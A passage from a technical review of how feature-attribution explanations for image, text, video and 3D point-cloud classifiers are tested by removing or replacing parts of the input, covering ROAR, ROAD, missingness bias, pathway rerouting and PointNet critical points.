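| Deleting words | Words that were apart become neighbours, which can change the meaning. |
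| Mask token | The model may never have met this marker while learning the task. |
| Vector of zeros in place of a word | It corresponds to no word in the language. |

The choice can reverse a conclusion about the evidence people use. Suppose a classifier assigns a "cat" score of 0.90 to a photograph of a black cat on snow, and people have marked the cat. The experimenter hides either the cat or, as a control, a patch of snow of the same size and shape.

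| Gap filled with (invented scores) | Cat hidden | Snow hidden | Extra drop from hiding the cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.80 | 0.55 | −0.25 |
| Blur | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Light grey, the photograph's average | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.56 |

Painting over the black cat in black leaves its silhouette in place, while a black patch on the snow looks like a second animal. An experimenter who used only black would conclude that the classifier relies more on the snow than on the cat, and one who used grey would conclude the opposite. Matching the control patch on the snow to the cat's size and shape doesn't solve this, because a black patch is much stranger on snow than on a black cat.

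Some of this dependence has nothing to do with strange inputs. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove that it arises even in a linear model, which multiplies each feature $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results. Replacing feature $i$ with the value $r$ lowers the output by

$$w_i(x_i - r)$$

With $r = 0$ the drop is $w_i x_i$. If the experimenter instead adds random noise with mean $n$, the output changes by $w_i n$ on average, whatever the feature's value. Suppose a marked feature has weight 2 and value 0.1, and an unmarked one has weight 1 and value 0.8. Setting each to zero changes the output by 0.2 for the marked feature and 0.8 for the unmarked one. Adding noise with mean 0.5 changes it by an average of 1.0 and 0.5, respectively. The unmarked feature matters more in the first test and the marked one in the second. Both results are correct, because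 the tests change the input in different ways.

Picard and colleagues then scored more than 15 ranking methods on ImageNet photographs with the deletion curve, and the order of the methods changed greatly with the replacement value. The insertion curve gave a much steadier order across 11 replacement values. However, 80% of the insertion score came from pictures far from the network's familiar inputs, whereas 80% of the deletion score came from fairly ordinary ones. Picard and colleagues explain that insertion starts from a picture containing only the replacement value, so the ranking that moves the network out of that strange state fastest scores highest.

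They also measured how much information each replacement value removed and how unusual the resulting image was for the network. Values that removed more information produced more unusual images, and filling the gap with an image generator did not avoid this trade-off. Most of the usual values weren't neutral, since the network still confidently predicted some class when they covered the entire image. The team instead proposed a picture optimised to bring the network's last internal layer close to zero. This improves the trade-off, but the picture is blank only to the network it was made for, so it doesn't show what would be blank to another network or a person.

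An easier precaution is to repeat the test with several replacement values. In their experiment on photographic composition, Dadras and colleagues used both blur and the average colour, and reached the same conclusion about the experts' regions with each. That agreement is more convincing than either result alone, although two replacement values can share a bias.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a more thorough remedy called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". To test a ranking of pixels by importance, they replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels in every training and test image with the average colour. At each level they trained five new networks from scratch and measured their accuracy. The new networks could adapt to the damage during training, so a large fall in accuracy should mean that the images had lost useful information. They tested 18 ranking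 methods on three collections of photographs. For comparison they used a random order and a simple edge detector, neither of which depends on the network.

Three popular gradient-based methods did worse than the random order at every level of removal on all three collections. Networks trained without the pixels these methods ranked most important were more accurate than networks trained without random ones. The same three methods had seemed to work when the team skipped the retraining. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from 15 noisy copies of each image, brought no improvement. But squaring the maps before averaging them, or taking their variance instead of their average, gave rankings far better than random.

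A retrained network is a different model, which makes it hard to draw conclusions about the original. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if retrained networks do worse without certain pixels, those pixels very probably informed the original network too. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more an indicator of a dataset's key features than a measure of a particular model. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) go further in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, arguing that there is no ambiguity about why a single trained model's confidence fell, because the model was responding to the experimenter's replacement of some features. In their view, asking what would have happened if the damaged input had been familiar means asking about a model with different training.

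A check that Hooker and colleagues ran on artificial data supports this objection, though they meant it to support ROAR. Each example had 16 features, given by

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10}$$

The label depends only on whether the signal $z$ is positive. Only the first four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are nonzero, so only four features contain the signal. All 16 contain the noise $\eta$, in amounts set by $\mathbf{d}$, and a little extra noise, $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$. Hooker and colleagues removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 that lack the signal. The original linear model soon lost accuracy, whereas retrained models lost none until the 12 were gone. They concluded that testing without retraining had made this useless ranking look good.

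The formula suggests another explanation, which is that the original model fails because it relied on the 12 removed features. The shared noise is much larger than the signal, and a model fitted to all 16 features can use those 12 to estimate the noise and subtract it. A retrained model can learn to cancel the noise using the four remaining features. Retraining therefore correctly shows that the task doesn't require the other 12, but wrongly suggests that the original model didn't use them. The networks that Zhu and colleagues trained on backgrounds, described earlier, have the same limitation.

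ROAR also tends to give blurry maps the best scores, as Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found on three collections of images in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. They altered maps without using the model or the data. Such changes cannot add information about the model, yet they often improved the ROAR score. Blurry maps probably do well because they remove solid areas, while speckled maps leave pixels around each gap that a new network can use to infer what is missing. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two successful methods seemed to remove whole objects. But solid areas can't be the whole explanation, because removing randomly scattered pixels still scored better than the three gradient methods.

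### What the shape of a mask gives away

Retraining can also let a network learn from where pixels were removed. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. If a ranking correctly puts the object's pixels first, removing them leaves a hole where the object was, and a retrained network can answer from the hole's position. Accuracy doesn't fall, so the ranking scores badly even though it was correct. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) use this example in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* to introduce what they call class information leakage.

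They measured the leak on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. For each photograph they made a mask marking only the positions of the pixels a ranking method had selected, and they trained a network on the masks alone. A network trained on one method's masks reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full photographs.

Rong and colleagues express the problem in terms of mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the damaged image. Then

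$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the visible pixels once the mask is known, which is what the experimenter wants to measure. The second is the information in the mask itself. The third is the information the mask would add to the damaged image. If the gaps are plainly visible in the damaged image, the mask adds nothing, so the third term is zero and all the information in the mask counts towards the result.

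The remedy is to fill the gaps so that they are hard to detect. Rong and colleagues replace each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. Each of the four direct neighbours has a weight of 1/6, and each diagonal neighbour has a weight of 1/12. If the direct neighbours have brightnesses of 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6 and the diagonal ones are all 0.5, the missing pixel becomes 2.0/6 + 2.0/12 = 0.5, plus the noise. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, a program solves for all the missing values together.

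This made different versions of the test agree much better. The table gives the rank correlation between their orderings of eight ranking methods.

| Versions compared | Gaps filled with the average colour | Gaps filled from neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-first and lowest-first removal, both with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Highest-first and lowest-first removal, both without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
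| With and without retraining, highest-first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, lowest-first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Retraining now made little difference, so Rong and colleagues dropped it. Their test, ROAD, takes less than 1% of the time ROAR does. Two tests can agree and both be wrong, however, and Song and colleagues found that ROAD also gives higher scores to blurry maps. Filling a small gap from its neighbours can also restore much of the evidence, as blurring can.

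Removing the parts marked in human maps can also reveal the correct label. If the removed region has the outline of a dog, the outline still shows that the image contained a dog, and in e-SNLI, as described earlier, the choice of marked words can indicate the label. The risk is greatest for a retrained model, which can learn to predict the label from which parts were removed. A model that wasn't trained on such inputs can't have learned to do this, but it may still recognise a silhouette.

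*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) avoids the leak by testing ranking methods on models with a backdoor, a planted trigger that makes the model give a chosen answer. Restoring the original pixels underneath the trigger leaks almost no information about that answer. The experimenter also knows which pixels caused the answer. But a method that finds a planted trigger may do badly on the more diffuse evidence in ordinary photographs.

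### Models that can leave a gap empty

With a vision transformer, an experimenter can remove part of an image without putting anything in its place. The model turns each patch of the image into a token that also records the patch's position, so the experimenter can drop some tokens and the model processes the rest. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) compared dropping tokens from ViT-S, a small vision transformer, with blacking out the same patches for ResNet-50, a convolutional network. They used ImageNet photographs and patches of 16 by 16 pixels.

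As the researchers blacked out more patches of a photograph, the convolutional network ResNet-50 increasingly classified it as a "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton", regardless of its content. The prediction often changed even when they removed the least important patches first. With a quarter of the image hidden, most of the new predictions were only weakly related to the original class. ViT-S's prediction stayed the same for much longer, and when it changed, the new class was usually related to the original. The researchers call ResNet-50's behaviour missingness bias.

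The bias can make a removal test useless. Jain and colleagues tested four rankings of the patches on ResNet-50 and ViT-S. Three came from applying LIME to the network itself, to a second network of the same design, and to a network of the other design. The fourth was random. On ResNet-50, removing the top patches changed the answer at about the same rate for all four, so the test couldn't distinguish an explanation of that network from a random ranking. On ViT-S, removal changed the answer most often with the network's own ranking and second most often with the ranking from the other ViT-S. The remaining two rankings had little effect.

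LIME works by hiding patches, so the bias also distorts its rankings. When Jain and colleagues used eight different colours to hide patches, the top patches for ResNet-50 agreed between colours hardly more than random choices would. ResNet-50's maps also looked less like what a person would choose than the transformer's did. The team based this on examples and didn't measure it, but it suggests that a badly chosen replacement value can make a model look less human than it is.

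Dropping tokens works only for transformers, and only if the experimenter can access their internals. The tokens also have to be dropped before the model mixes information between patches, as they were here but not in the token-deletion test by Lan and colleagues. A transformer trained on complete images has never processed an image with half its tokens missing. ViT-S evidently copes well, but keeping the same answer doesn't by itself show that the test is fair, since a model that ignored its input would do that too. The test also distinguished the four rankings, which is better evidence that it is fair.

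Jain and colleagues found that retraining helps networks that can't drop patches. After they retrained ResNet-50 with a random half of the patches blacked out, the test could distinguish the four rankings on that network too.

### Making damaged inputs familiar

Hase and colleagues developed this idea for text, starting with a more exact account of what is wrong with strange inputs. Suppose someone trains BERT to judge the sentiment of single words, then measures each word's importance by replacing it with a mask token. The damaged input is always a lone mask token, which never appeared in that training, so the model's output for it depends on accidents such as the random numbers training started from. If one version of the model gives the mask token a score of 0.5 and another gives it 0.8, a word that scores 0.9 in both has an importance of 0.4 in the first and 0.1 in the second. The importance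 score therefore mostly reflects chance, although people expect it to reflect what the model learned from data.

Hase and colleagues removed the same random words from film reviews (SST-2) and sentence pairs (SNLI) in five ways to find out which was least disruptive. They used ten trained copies each of BERT and RoBERTa for each dataset. Models were most accurate when the removed words were replaced with a mask token or when the model was prevented from attending to them. Replacing words with a vector of zeros lowered BERT's accuracy on film reviews by up to 10.45 points more than using the mask token. Deleting words lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.72 points more than blocking attention. Averaging the model's outputs over words that a second model had filled in was regularly more than ten points less accurate than the best method.

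The poor result for generated words is surprising, because the completed sentences should look the most natural. Hase and colleagues take lower accuracy as a sign of stranger inputs, but accuracy can also fall when a fluent replacement changes the meaning of the sentence. If a generator completes "a ... film" with "great" where the reviewer wrote "dreadful", the model may predict a positive review, which fits the new sentence but not the original label.

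Their main remedy is to include damaged texts in training. For every training text, they added a copy with the same label that kept only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six collections, but it made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on damaged texts and almost eliminated the differences between replacements.

Training on damaged texts also changed the results of removal tests. On SNLI, the team used a random search to find the small sets of words that best preserved the model's answer. An ordinary BERT was 1.5 points more confident on these fragments than on the full text, while the BERT trained on damaged texts was 15.4 points less confident. On BoolQ, removing the words found by a similar search lowered the ordinary model's confidence by 56 points and that of the model trained on damaged texts by 32. Ordinary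 models had seemed easier to explain because a search can so easily find strange inputs that raise or lower their confidence.

This method has an advantage over ROAR, which trains new models for every ranking and level of damage. The experimenter trains only one model and can then test its individual predictions. But if the question is about a model already in use, such as a commercial system, this method still tests a different model. Hase and colleagues add that the training isn't guaranteed to remove every effect of chance.

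Researchers also have to choose how to train the model to respond to a fragment, and more than one choice is reasonable. Hase and colleagues kept the original label, which encourages a model to answer even when the deciding words are missing. In the input-reduction experiment described earlier, Feng, Wallace and colleagues trained their models to be uncertain about fragments. A person who saw only "a film with a" would presumably be uncertain too, so the second choice may be closer to human behaviour. Either choice partly determines, before the test begins, how the model will respond.

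### Keeping the amount of text equal

Even with a suitable replacement, a comparison is unfair if one ranking removes more of the input than another. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) found this flaw in an earlier test for models that generate text. The test keeps each word with a probability equal to its importance score, which lies between 0 and 1, so a word scored 0.9 has a 90% chance of staying in the text. The experimenter then measures how much the model's next-word predictions change. A method that gives every word a high score keeps more of the text, and can do well for that reason alone.

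Their correction raises every score $s_i$ to the same power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average over the $m$ words equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Suppose one method gives four words scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, so that 2.8 of them survive on average. Another gives 0.81, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.04, so that about one survives. If the target is an average survival rate of 0.4, or 1.6 of the four words, the second method needs $\alpha = 0.5$, which turns its scores into 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. The first method needs a power above 1 to reach the same target. Raising scores to a positive power doesn't change how either method ranks the words.

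Supporters of these random removals also hoped that they would produce less unusual inputs than cutting a fixed set of words. That seems doubtful, because each draw either keeps a word whole or replaces it with zeros, and Hase and colleagues found zeros to be one of the more disruptive replacements. Controlling the amount removed does still make the comparison fairer.

Huang and Chan also separate the loss of a removed word's content from the shift of attention to other words. In one version of their test, the model recalculates its attention weights for the damaged text. In the other, it keeps the weights from the intact text, so the result mainly reflects the lost content. This second version changes the input but also interferes with the model, as Serrano and Smith's zeroing of attention weights does.

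### The same answer by another route

All these remedies measure the model's output. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) argue that this is not enough, because a model can give its original answer to a damaged image through internal features that played no part in its answer to the intact one. They call this pathway rerouting. To demonstrate it, they wrote a program that searches directly for the map with the best insertion curve, then examined what happened inside the network.

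Their check starts with the intact image. They switch off channels (groups of internal features) one at a time, always choosing the one that lowers the probability of the answer most, until that probability has halved. They then rerun the insertion test with the same channels off and divide the new area under the insertion curve by the old one. If this ratio, $\rho$, is 0.4, then 40% of the score remains without the channels that supported the original answer.

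| Ranking, for ResNet50 on ImageNet | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 | 0.433 |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.125 | 0.382 |
| Optimised for insertion | 0.849 | 0.207 | 0.822 |
| Optimised for insertion, with internal features held near their original values | 0.590 | 0.121 | 0.422 |

The optimised map had by far the best insertion score, and it kept 82% of that score when the selected channels were switched off. Switching off the same number of random channels barely changed any method's score, so the other methods' scores fell because of the particular channels they lost. A high $\rho$ could also come from optimised pictures that gave the answer more support than it needed, so losing some hardly mattered. But two other results suggest rerouting. The optimised pictures moved the network's internal features much further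 from their original values than other methods did. Starting from an entirely black image, with no evidence from any photograph, the program also got convolutional networks to give a requested answer in 92.8% to 100% of cases.

In the last row of the table, the program rejects changes that would push internal features further from their values for the intact image. This reduced the black-image successes to about 0.1% and brought $\rho$ back into the normal range, but it also removed much of the gain in insertion. Zhang and McMillan note that every damaged image alters the internal features to some degree, so $\rho$ can be used to compare methods, but no single value separates faithful maps from unfaithful ones. On a vision transformer, a patch-removal version of the check could not distinguish the optimised map from those produced by two established methods.

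Murray and Gold raised the same doubt about people who see a picture through bubbles. Researchers can at least look inside a model to see whether this has happened.

Insertion and deletion curves have meanwhile become something to optimise. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, trained a second network, called Ra-NEM, to produce maps with good curves for a given classifier. They score a map by its insertion area minus its deletion area. Averaged over four classifiers and 1,000 photographs, Ra-NEM scored 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE, although it came only fifth on one of the four. They also varied the replacement value for one classifier:

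| Replacement value, for ConvNeXt | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.466 | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| Random noise | 0.429 | 0.266 | 0.138 |
| Blur | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.160 |

The three methods keep the same order, but Ra-NEM's lead over RISE shrinks from 0.199 with black replacement to 0.063 with blur. The gap between methods therefore depends heavily on the replacement value.

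Once a method has been trained to do well on these curves, a good score shows that the training worked, but it's no longer independent evidence that the map reveals what the classifier normally uses. Zhang and McMillan's black images show how misleading such a score can be. Ra-NEM has some protection against this. It is trained on one set of photographs and tested on others, so it can't be tuned to each test image, and its training uses both curves with three kinds of replacement. Møller and colleagues also report good results on other measures, but the one closest to a test of faithfulness measures the smallest removal that changes the answer, so it is also a removal test. They didn't check for rerouting.

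In Dadras and colleagues' experiment, removing regions proposed by a network did more damage than removing the experts' regions. The experts did not choose their regions to produce a steep curve, so a program optimised to do that will nearly always beat them. The model may still rely on the regions in a human map that loses this comparison. Comparing the human map with matched random regions tests whether it does.

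### Regenerating the input without part of its content

An experimenter can also have a generator rebuild the whole input without some of its content, instead of filling in only the part that was removed. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev (2026) did this in *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* for systems that score how abnormal each moment of security-camera footage is. These detectors receive features, which are lists of numbers that summarise the video, so the researchers regenerated the features instead of pixels.

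A vision-language model first described the training videos as chains of agents, their actions and the outcomes. A second model learned to predict such chains from a video's features. A third, a diffusion model, learned to rebuild the features from a noisy copy, guided by the complete description. To test a detector, the researchers removed every chain that led to an outcome and rebuilt the features from what was left. If $\hat{x}_{\text{graph}}$ is the version rebuilt from the complete description, $\hat{x}_m$ the version with parts missing, and $\Phi$ the detector's performance over the whole collection, the effect is

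$$\Delta_m = \Phi(\hat{x}_{\text{graph}}) - \Phi(\hat{x}_m)$$

Both versions have been through the generator, so any harm from rebuilding should largely cancel out. Rebuilding alone lowered AUC by at most 0.30 points (on a scale of 0 to 100) for the six detectors in the main experiment, while removing the outcome chains lowered it by 4.23 to 6.78 points. As a control, the researchers removed the same number of randomly chosen items from each description, and the results ranged from a gain of 1.45 points to a loss of 1.13.

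They then compared how far each removal moved the features, which few earlier experiments had done. The typical random removal moved the features further than removing the outcome chains did, or about as far when only the abnormal videos were counted. So the size of the change can't explain why the outcome chains mattered more. This control is stronger than matching only the number of removed items, because it also roughly matches how much the input changed.

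The researchers also showed how a generator can produce a false result of this kind. They trained another generator with the added goal of changing its output when outcome chains were missing. With this generator, removing outcome chains did clearly more harm than random removal for only one of the six detectors, and clearly less for two. Its output changed drastically for any description it hadn't been trained on, so the detectors' scores no longer reflected which content was missing.

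The successful version has this problem too. The model that encodes the descriptions was trained to respond strongly to missing outcome chains, using labels that mark which videos are abnormal. Without that training, removing outcome chains had no more effect than removing random items, so the encoding may represent abnormality in general as well as particular outcomes. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev therefore interpret $\Delta_m$ as dependence on the content that the description controls, not as proof that a concept has been removed. The chains also depend on which model generated them. When three vision-language models described the same videos, their descriptions largely matched on the people and events but seldom on how these were connected. The experiment had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether a viewer would judge the footage by the same outcomes.

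### Pitfalls and controls

| Pitfall | Control | Problem that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The replacement value adds evidence or leaves some behind. | Repeat the test with several replacement values, each with matched random removals. | The values may share a bias, and a random gap may look more or less strange than the chosen one. |
| The score falls because the input is unfamiliar. | Retrain on damaged inputs for each ranking, as in ROAR. | The results describe new models, which may use different evidence from the original. |
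| The shape of the gap reveals the class. | Fill gaps so that they are hard to detect, as in ROAD. | The filling can restore evidence, and the test still favours blurry maps. |
| A network treats black patches as objects. | Use a transformer and drop the patches. | This requires access to the model, and the dropping must come before patches exchange information. |
| The response to a damaged input depends on chance. | Include damaged inputs in the model's training. | This is no help with a finished model, and the training partly decides how the model treats fragments. |
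| One ranking keeps more of the input than another. | Fix the expected amount kept. | The input remains unusual. |
| The model reaches the same answer by a different internal route. | Switch off the features behind the original answer and repeat the test. | Switching off features is also unnatural, and no threshold separates good maps from bad. |
| A method was optimised for the test that judges it. | Judge it by a different kind of test, such as finding a planted trigger. | Success there may not carry over to ordinary inputs. |
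| A generator creates the difference it is meant to measure. | Train it only to rebuild inputs, and compare with random removals that change the input as much. | The result depends on how the generator represents the content. |
| The same damage disturbs a model more than a person. | Test both with several kinds of damage. | Each version needs new volunteers, and no kind of damage is sure to disturb both equally. |

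## Removing points and scrambling parts of 3D shapes, 2017 to 2026

A point cloud records a 3D shape as a list of positions on its surface. Because the space around an object is already empty, an experimenter can delete a chair's leg without putting a black or blurred patch in its place, and a person will see a chair with three legs. But many models can't process a shorter list of points, and the usual substitutes for deletion cause other problems.

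Most of the experiments use ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 computer-designed objects in 40 categories, with 1,024 points taken from the surface of each.

### PointNet and its critical points

Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), in *PointNet*, introduced a network that works on the points directly. In its basic form, it passes each point separately through the same small network $h$, which turns the point's three coordinates into a list of $K$ numbers. It then keeps only the largest value in each of the $K$ positions, a step called max pooling, and classifies the shape from those. If $S$ is the cloud and $\gamma$ the final classifier, the output is

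$$f(S) = \gamma\left(\max_{x \in S} h(x)\right)$$

Suppose $K$ is 2 and $h$ gives $(0.9, 0.1)$ for point A, $(0.2, 0.8)$ for point B and $(0.7, 0.6)$ for point C. The largest first value is 0.9, from A, and the largest second value is 0.8, from B. C supplies neither, so deleting it cannot change the output. Qi and colleagues call points like A and B critical points. They proved that every cloud has a critical set of at most $K$ points, and that deleting any of the other points leaves the output unchanged. In their pictures, the critical points roughly trace the object's skeleton.

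A model's design alone rarely shows that some parts of an input cannot matter. But the critical points, while sufficient for the output, may not be necessary. If A is deleted, C replaces it and the largest values become 0.7 and 0.8, which may well lead to the same answer. The limit of $K$ points is also loose, because $K$ was 1,024 in their network, the same as the number of points in a cloud. A critical set has fewer than 1,024 points only when single points supply several of the largest values.

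When Qi and colleagues deleted a random half of each shape's points, PointNet's accuracy fell by less than 4 percentage points. The accuracy of VoxNet, which first converts the points to a grid of filled and empty cells, fell from 86.3% to 46.0%.

*Do Point Cloud Models Learn Object Contour Features?* (Tan, 2025) reports that networks like PointNet learn the contours of objects in their intermediate layers, and presents this as evidence against the view that they base their output on critical points. Both could be true, because the proof about critical points concerns which points can affect the output, and contours may be what those points convey.

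Later networks mix information between neighbouring points. DGCNN, for example, compares each point with the 20 points whose features are most similar to its own. Deleting a point from the input also changes the features of points that had it as a neighbour, so these networks have no simple list of critical points.

### Deleting, moving and copying points

*Interpreting Representation Quality of DNNs for 3D Point Cloud Processing*, by Shen, Ren and colleagues, explains why deleting points can fail outright. PointNet++, a successor to PointNet that groups nearby points, needs more than 512 points for its first layer, and DGCNN needs more than 20 to find neighbours. To test small regions on their own, Shen and colleagues therefore moved all the other points to the centre of the cloud instead of deleting them.

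*PointCloud Saliency Maps* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) proposed moving points to the centre of a cloud as a substitute for deleting them. The researchers reasoned that a point at the centre tells a network nothing about the shape, because every cloud is centred on the same spot. They tested this on thousands of pairs of clouds, deleting 100 points from one cloud and moving the same 100 to the centre in the other. PointNet gave both clouds the same label in more than 95% of pairs. Deleting 100 random points rarely changes PointNet's label anyway, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, but it also held when they chose the points by importance. They tested only PointNet, and the result may not hold for networks that compare neighbouring points, because the moved points form a dense cluster that no real object has.

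Another option is to replace each deleted point with a copy of one that remains. Fu, Kellman and Lu (2026), in *Hierarchical abstraction drives human-like 3-D shape processing in deep learning models*, used copies of the first point in the list when training their models. For basic PointNet, copying is equivalent to deletion, because repeating a value doesn't change the maximum it takes over the points. Copying isn't equivalent for DGCNN, because it also uses each point's 20 nearest neighbours. If 100 points share one position, the nearest neighbours of each are its own copies, so the part of the network that uses neighbours gets no information about the surface around them.

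### Dropping points by saliency score

Zheng and colleagues used the move towards the centre to score points. Let $L$ be the network's loss, which is large when it gives the correct category a low probability, and let $r_i$ be the distance of point $i$ from the centre. The score is

$$s_i = -\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i}\, r_i^{2}$$

A positive score means that moving the point inwards would raise the loss, so the point helps the network. The factor $r_i^2$ favours outlying points. If two points have the same gradient but one is twice as far out, its score is four times as high. (The team allowed other powers of $r_i$ but used this one in its main tests.)

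They then deleted up to 200 of the 1,024 points. They removed the highest-scored points five at a time, recalculating the scores after each step, and the lowest-scored points all at once. The table shows accuracy on ModelNet40.

| Network | Random points dropped | Highest-scored dropped | Lowest-scored dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 87–89% | 44.3% | 91.4% |
| PointNet++ | 88–90% | 58.5% | 91.1% |
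| DGCNN | 89–91% | 64.2% | 91.3% |

Dropping the lowest-scored points made the networks more accurate than they were on whole clouds, by a fraction of a percentage point for DGCNN and about two percentage points for PointNet. Zheng and colleagues compare this to removing noise. But the scores are calculated from the loss, which depends on the correct category. When a network misclassifies a shape, the points with negative scores push it away from the correct label, and dropping them can correct the mistake. The gain shows that such points exist, but nobody could obtain it without knowing the shape's category.

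The large fall in the middle column shows that these networks depend on the highest-scored points far more than on random ones, but the comparison exaggerates the difference because the two sets of points were arranged differently. Zheng and colleagues observed that the highest-scored points always formed clusters, such as the base of a lamp, whereas the random points were scattered. *OccAM's Laser* (2022), which studies detectors that find cars and people in laser scans of streets, removes random points only from inside the detected objects. Most other points in a scan are irrelevant to any detection, so removing them would make the control too easy to beat.

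Two further results support the scores. Dropping the critical points that supplied the most maxima lowered PointNet's accuracy to 58.1%, a smaller drop than choosing points by score caused, perhaps because other points can often replace a critical one. Clouds reduced using PointNet's scores also caused many errors in PointNet++ and DGCNN, so the missing clusters held information that those networks also relied on.

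Zheng and colleagues add that people would also mistake some of the reduced shapes for other objects, and that the dropped clusters are the important ones "even in human eyes". They base this on examples and report no experiment with people. If the claim is right, the results are harder to interpret. A chair without its back is a stool, so a network that answers "stool" has named the new shape correctly, even though it has lost the evidence for "chair".

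The choice of substitute affects these tests as much as the replacement value affects tests on photographs. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing Point Cloud Classifiers by Curvature Smoothing*, object that a point remains part of the shape wherever it is moved. They remove features by flattening them instead. Their program fits a plane to the neighbours of a point $p$, finds the nearest position $h$ on that plane, and moves the point towards it:

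$$p' = p + \lambda(h - p)$$

A second step pushes the points partly back so that the shape doesn't shrink. After many repetitions, corners and edges disappear and a closed surface approaches a sphere. Chen and colleagues searched for the points whose smoothing most affected a network called PointConv, then compared their ranking with Zheng and colleagues' in both kinds of test. The figures are average scores for the correct category as more top-ranked points were removed, so a lower figure indicates a better ranking.

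| Ranking | Top points smoothed | Top points deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 0.221 | 0.407 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 0.260 | 0.279 |

Each ranking performs best on the test it was designed for. For a tent, Chen and colleagues' ranking picks out the flat ground, and the other picks out points along the frame. The network may use both sets of points, since smoothing destroys the surface shape and deletion leaves parts of the object without points.

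### People and models on thinned and block-like shapes

Fu and colleagues gave the same damaged point clouds to people and to two models, DGCNN and Point Transformer. Point Transformer uses attention weights to combine each point with its 16 nearest neighbours in space. It keeps a quarter of the points at each of four stages, going from 1,024 to 4, so each remaining point summarises a larger region. DGCNN keeps every point.

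For the first experiment, the team took seven objects from each of ten categories, such as chair, stool, cup and piano, and randomly kept between 20% and 100% of the points. Participants watched the points rotate for three seconds and chose one of the ten categories. Each of 55 people saw every object once, at one density. Another 47 saw the objects upside down.

With 20% of the points left, people were right 86.4% of the time, Point Transformer 87.1% and DGCNN 48.6%. With 30% left, people scored 88.9% and DGCNN 64.3%. People did worse on upside-down objects but still outperformed both models on them. Neither model had trained on upside-down objects.

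Random thinning measures how well a person or model copes with sparse input, but doesn't show which points they use. A person could recognise a chair by its back and Point Transformer by its legs, and both would do well on a cloud that keeps a fifth of the points in each part. This experiment includes a random-removal control but not the targeted removal it would normally accompany.

Fu and colleagues trained both DGCNN and Point Transformer with a random share of the points missing, anywhere from none to 87.5%, so unfamiliarity with sparse clouds alone is unlikely to explain DGCNN's failure. This training also partly produced Point Transformer's human-like tolerance, while the participants had presumably had little practice with point clouds. DGCNN may have failed because it compares each point with a fixed number of neighbours. Twenty neighbours are 2% of a full cloud but about 10% of one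 with 205 points, so in the sparser cloud the network compares each point with others much further away.

The second experiment changed fine surface detail while roughly preserving the overall shape. The team laid a 3D grid over each object, kept the cubes that contained points, and sampled new points from the surfaces of those cubes, so the object looked as if it were built from toy bricks. The 60 human participants were 93.8% accurate with the smallest cubes, 91.8% and 84.3% with the next two sizes, and 66.8% with the largest. Point Transformer's accuracy also declined gradually. DGCNN's accuracy fell from 95.7% at the third size to 74.3% at the largest. Fu and colleagues describe this as brittle and attribute it to reliance on local features.

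Those figures don't fit that explanation well, because DGCNN was more accurate than people at both sizes, by 11 and 7 percentage points. If it depended on fine surface detail more than people do, it should have done worse than them when that detail was gone. Its accuracy declined in a different pattern from theirs, but that is a much weaker finding. The largest cubes probably also damage the overall shape by thickening thin legs and closing gaps.

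Other evidence disagrees on whether DGCNN relies on local detail. Zheng and colleagues found that missing points affected it least of their three networks, and concluded that it depends more on the entire cloud than on particular segments. Their test removed at most a fifth of the points, while Fu and colleagues removed up to four-fifths, so the two results are compatible, although the interpretations conflict.

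Shen and colleagues tested the question more directly, by measuring how much two regions of a cloud contribute together beyond what each contributes separately. Let $v(S)$ be the network's log-odds for the correct category when only the regions in $S$ are in place. For regions $i$ and $j$, with $m$ other regions in place, the interaction is

$$I^{(m)}(i,j) = \mathbb{E}_{|S|=m}\left[v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)\right]$$

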